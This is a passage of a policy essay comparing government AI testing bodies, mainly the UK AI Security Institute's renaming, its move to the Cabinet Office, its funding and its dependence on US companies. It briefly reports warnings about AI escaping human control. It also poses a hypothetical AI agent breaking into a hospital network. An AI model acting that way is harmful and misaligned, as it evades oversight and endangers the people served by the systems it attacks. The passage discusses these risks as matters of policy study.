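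Civilian leadership didn't guarantee a broad scope either. A civilian agency chaired TRAINS and a health body belonged to it, but it never covered unfair hiring software or the effect of chatbots on lonely teenagers. Restoring the 2024 arrangement would do little for the people who worry most about such harms.

The NSA may also have a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a newly discovered flaw helps it break in only until someone repairs it. The order involves the Treasury and CISA to get flaws repaired quickly, but those two agencies may be unable to check whether the NSA passes on everything it learns from the tests.

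Critics of the centre's reported link to the White House fear that officials will soften or hide unwelcome findings to please the technology industry, which is almost the opposite of a security takeover. Sacks has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, whichever agency runs the tests. But OpenAI has asked for a stronger centre with more resources, so not all the companies want weaker testing. Companies may prefer a civilian agency they know to a secret process that could delay a product for reasons they are never told.

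### What Congress or the chief of staff could change

A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's present role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder for a later administration to abolish, but it would not by itself require the NSA to consult the centre or anyone to act on its findings.

The same bill calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Department, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may be reluctant to accept findings that a profitable model is dangerous. A move to the War Department would put TRAINS under a military department even if the same people still chaired it. The Energy Department would be harder to classify, since its laboratories do both open science and weapons research.

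A more ambitious draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors. It has little chance in the present Congress, but Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan has criticised the Super Intelligence Force for having no lasting strategy with congressional backing. From January, Democratic-led committees could also demand the TRAINS membership list and any written instruction to stop publishing.

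The task force's charter allows another transfer sooner than that. When the 120 days end, Wiles can extend the group or give its functions to a different agency. If she chose the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, an intelligence service would permanently hold the coordinating role that Clayton now holds as chair of a temporary group. Choosing the Commerce Department would return the role to the department that houses the civilian centre, as Canada's drug strategy returned to Health.

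## The UK AI Security Institute and inter-ministerial AI safety institutes elsewhere

Some members of Congress want to move CAISI, the American testing centre, out of the Commerce Department. In July 2026 the British government moved its equivalent, the AI Security Institute, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. It had narrowed the institute's remit in February 2025, when it replaced "safety" with "security" in the name.

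No police ministry or intelligence service has taken over the institute, although it works more closely with both than it used to. It belongs to one department and its own staff do the testing, so it isn't strictly a coordination body. Security agencies could still gain influence over it through joint projects and the choice of research topics.

### A new name and a narrower remit

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, according to *Nate Burnikell*, the UK government's biography of one of the institute's senior staff. According to the technology magazine eWeek, it originally aimed to "explore all the risks", including social harms. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, recalls that the founders also wanted it to deal with chemical and biological weapons and with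 the possibility of people losing control of a superintelligent system.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns and stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

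A new criminal misuse team would work jointly with the Home Office. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. For example, the team might test whether a developer's safeguards stop people from producing such images, and the Home Office could use the results when drafting new offences. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, but it mainly helps organisations defend their networks, and in that respect it resembles the American agency CISA more than the NSA.

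Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek called the new remit a significant departure. Both views could be right if the institute had promised in 2023 to study social harms but had done little work on bias. Counting its published evaluations of bias before and after February 2025 would show how much of that work it gave up.

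Suppose a council uses an AI system to sort housing applications, and the system ranks people with foreign names lower. Under the 2023 aim, the institute could have tested the underlying model for this fault before anyone bought it. The government now expects other bodies to handle such cases. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces a minister's answer from October 2025 to a parliamentary question about giving the institute binding powers. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and mentioned data protection and equality law. A regulator working this way would examine the council's system after the council had started using it.

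This change fits none of the four outcomes used to judge the other cases, because social harms dropped out of the institute's stated remit but no welfare agency had held a seat there.

### The argument over security

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted the partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of advanced AI in defence and national security. AI companies had recently announced that they were supplying their models for such uses. AI Now warned that the models' cyber vulnerabilities could endanger national security.

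The government had described the partnership as a way to assess the risks of these models, which is different from helping the armed forces use them. AI Now's concern is still reasonable, because an institute that relies on the defence laboratory's experts might hesitate to publish a finding that a model the army has bought is easy to hack. If the institute published a critical evaluation of a military system, that would be good evidence against the concern.

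UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that works to make data and AI benefit society, was also disappointed. The critics' best argument is probably that unfair decisions about jobs, housing and benefits can already do harm, while an AI-assisted biological attack remains a possibility. A government that tests only for the worst outcomes may learn little about these more common harms.

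Defenders of the change can reply that the attack could kill thousands of people and that few others can test for it. A university can check a hiring system for bias by sending it invented job applications, but it can't easily check whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, because the test is dangerous and some of the necessary knowledge is secret. Kyle (2025) defended the name in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, saying it better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications.

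I think this is a good reason to put severe misuse first, but a weaker reason to rule out a focus on bias. Unlike most regulators, the institute sees models before release. If its staff already have a new model for three weeks, testing it for bias would take much less effort than arranging separate access for another regulator. The decision to name freedom of speech as well suggests that ministers may also have wanted to keep the institute out of political arguments about what chatbots should be allowed to say.

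### What the institute still studies

The institute has continued to publish research on at least one effect of AI on society. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) mentions a 2025 study that found chatbots can change people's political opinions. The study, published in *Science*, used large-scale experiments to examine what makes conversational AI persuasive. The AI Security Institute still features it on its website.

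The institute's research on persuasion is only moderate evidence that it kept its interest in society after the change of name. Persuasion is also a security subject because a foreign government could use chatbots to influence an election, so the institute might well have studied it under either name. Research on whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier would be stronger evidence, because it is harder to justify as protection against an enemy.

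The cyber research is easier to connect with the new name. In spring 2026 the institute tested models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled person 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. The institute also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

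The UK AI Security Institute has kept publishing, while its American counterpart, which does not have "security" in its name, has stopped releasing assessments. The name of such a body is therefore a poor guide to how open it will be.

Ministers said from the beginning that the security institute would not neglect the risk that AI systems escape human control, even though no criminal or hostile state need be involved. The government's statement of 24 February 2025, republished on the parliamentary records site Parallel Parliament (2025), warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

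In November 2026, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter. The institute believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee, and his office published the letter the same day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

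### A director from GCHQ

In 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said the appointment confirmed the institute's focus on national security and was likely to strengthen its partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont's official UK government biography, *Adam Beaumont*, says he had also led the response to major terrorist incidents.

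For about a year, someone from an intelligence service ran the institute day to day. But the institute remained part of DSIT, so this was at most a partial change of lead. It would be a stronger example if GCHQ had continued to employ him, because a seconded director still partly answers to the agency he came from. He doesn't seem to have viewed AI only as an intelligence officer would, since he told The Star that a major fear was the technology's ability to mimic human behaviour.

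In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete replaced him as director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had founded a technology company, advised the government on AI and helped to establish the institute, so his appointment returned the post to the civilian side.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT the same month. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, public-sector use of AI and the institute went to the Cabinet Office, responsibility for online safety and disinformation went to the culture department, and science went to the business department.

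The institute's move fits the explanation based on a government's own choices, since it came with a new prime minister and affected several bodies at once. The same reorganisation moved the equality office to the local government ministry and the fraud authority to the Department for Work and Pensions. There is no sign that the police or the intelligence services had asked for the institute's move, and neither gained control of it.

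The institute moved in the opposite direction from MIVILUDES, the French mission on cults, whose budget shrank for years while it was still under the prime minister. Being close to the centre of government helps when the prime minister is interested in the subject, as Burnham is, but may help little otherwise.

Several of the institute's people now work closely with the prime minister. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ollie Ilott, who led the institute before Beaumont, heads a new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office. Jade Leung, the institute's former chief technology officer, is now the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In the United States, by contrast, the testing centre's evaluations had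 little effect on the decision about Anthropic's Mythos model.

The move may expose the institute to pressure unrelated to security. The taskforce is supposed to find ways to use AI for growth, and the Cabinet Office is also responsible for getting civil servants to use it. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model that the Cabinet Office was about to give to thousands of officials, the department would have reasons both to publish the finding and to delay it.

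At the end of November, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Unlike the institute, the committee is a true coordination body. Two things to watch are how many health, education and welfare ministers sit on it beside the home and defence secretaries, and which department prepares its papers.

### Who gets the new money

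The institute is large for such a body. The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money was part of an AI security package that the trade association techUK totals at more than £415 million in *Budget Bytes*.

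| Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing models, research and technical standards |
| New vulnerability centre at the NCSC | £70m | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents for cyber defence |

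The institute receives 29 per cent of this, much more than the NCSC's new centre. There is no sign here that the government is underfunding a civilian body while paying an intelligence agency to do the same work. Outside the security package, an AI Economics Institute received £23 million, about a fifth of what the AI Security Institute received.

Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents act on their own. The NCSC and the institute were already working on the response to such incidents in October, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026).

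This unit could become a British case of replacement. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network. The institute can explain how the model behaved in tests, but someone has to decide whether hospitals should stop using it immediately. If the unit belonged to the NCSC and made that decision, the institute could lose influence over what happens to dangerous models, even while keeping its budget and scientists. If the institute ran the unit itself, its scientists would take on work more like a police investigation.

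### Japan and the international network

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that ten other countries, including France and Japan, now have organisations similar to the UK AI Security Institute, often set up with British help.

Japan's AI Safety Institute is closer to a coordination body than Britain's. The Japanese government opened it in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Participants from the start included the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, the National Police Agency, and the ministries of defence, foreign affairs, internal affairs, education and science, and the economy. The first executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from an insurance company.

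Police and defence officials were therefore founding participants in a body with a civilian host, much as the NSA was in the American task force TRAINS. The education ministry is the closest of these to a welfare agency, but it probably takes part because it also runs science policy. Since the police and the defence ministry had seats from the start, their membership does not show a change of lead. The lead would clearly change if either one came to chair the ministries' meetings or house the staff.

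The national institutes cooperate through a network that governments agreed to create in 2024. In December 2025, its members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They didn't replace "safety" with "security", so dropping the word doesn't necessarily mean a move towards the intelligence agencies.

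The new name describes a technical purpose, which governments can agree on more easily than on which dangers matter most. Two institutes that test the same model with different instructions can get different results, and they need common methods to find out why. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. An institute may influence the work of others by writing software they depend on, even if it does not chair any joint body.

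### Dependence on companies and on Washington

The British institute can't make companies hand over their models, and their agreements to give it access are still voluntary. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs reported in 2024 that some developers had not given the institute access before release, although they had agreed to at the Bletchley summit.

In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days. The institute said Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the United States could use one model, Mythos 5.1, but ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute's scientists were testing the latest models,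 including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Resource dependence theory fits the institute better than it fits most of the policing cases. An unreleased model is essential to the institute's main work, the company that built it decides who may see it, and no one else can supply it. But under the theory, the powerful parties are the companies and the American government, not GCHQ or the Home Office. Unlike the police on a youth violence panel, OpenAI can limit what the institute learns without belonging to any British body.

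The institute can reduce this dependence in ways that correspond quite closely to the four Emerson described. It can test open-weight models, although this leaves it several months behind. It can make itself useful to the companies, and has already found dozens of vulnerabilities in their models before release. Burnham is looking for allies through the G20. He wants its members to agree on independent checks of developers, and the institute is due to publish details of new standards for them to discuss. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute also do more work that doesn't require early access, such as helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers.

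A legal duty to take part is less promising here than it was for British schools and councils. Parliament could require companies to submit their models before selling them in Britain, and Narayan has said the government will legislate wherever necessary. But a company could delay releasing the model in Britain or not release it there at all. If the American government told it to withhold a model, the company would face conflicting legal or political demands, and its headquarters, engineers and computers would mostly be in the United States.

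### Trust without clients

AI institutes have no patients or pupils who might stop talking to them, so the confidentiality explanation for departures mostly doesn't apply. The nearest equivalent is a company that shows them an unfinished model. It might withhold technical details if it feared that GCHQ would learn of a flaw and keep it secret to exploit it for spying.

There is little sign so far that AI companies have become less willing to work with the UK institute since it was renamed. Anthropic said on the day of the renaming that it would continue to work closely with the institute, and Google DeepMind has since expanded its research agreement. These companies also have lawyers and can refuse access, unlike a teenager whose teacher has referred him to the police. The concern would deserve more weight if the companies began to show models to civilian testers elsewhere but not to the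 British institute.

Welfare agencies may yet have a security reason to take part. In November 2026 a cyber-attack forced services of the Department for Work and Pensions offline. While the investigation was still under way, Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack. The department pays benefits to millions of people, so an attack that began as a problem for the NCSC could leave families without rent money. The department's officials would know which payments to restore first and which claimants couldn't wait, while the institute and GCHQ probably wouldn't.
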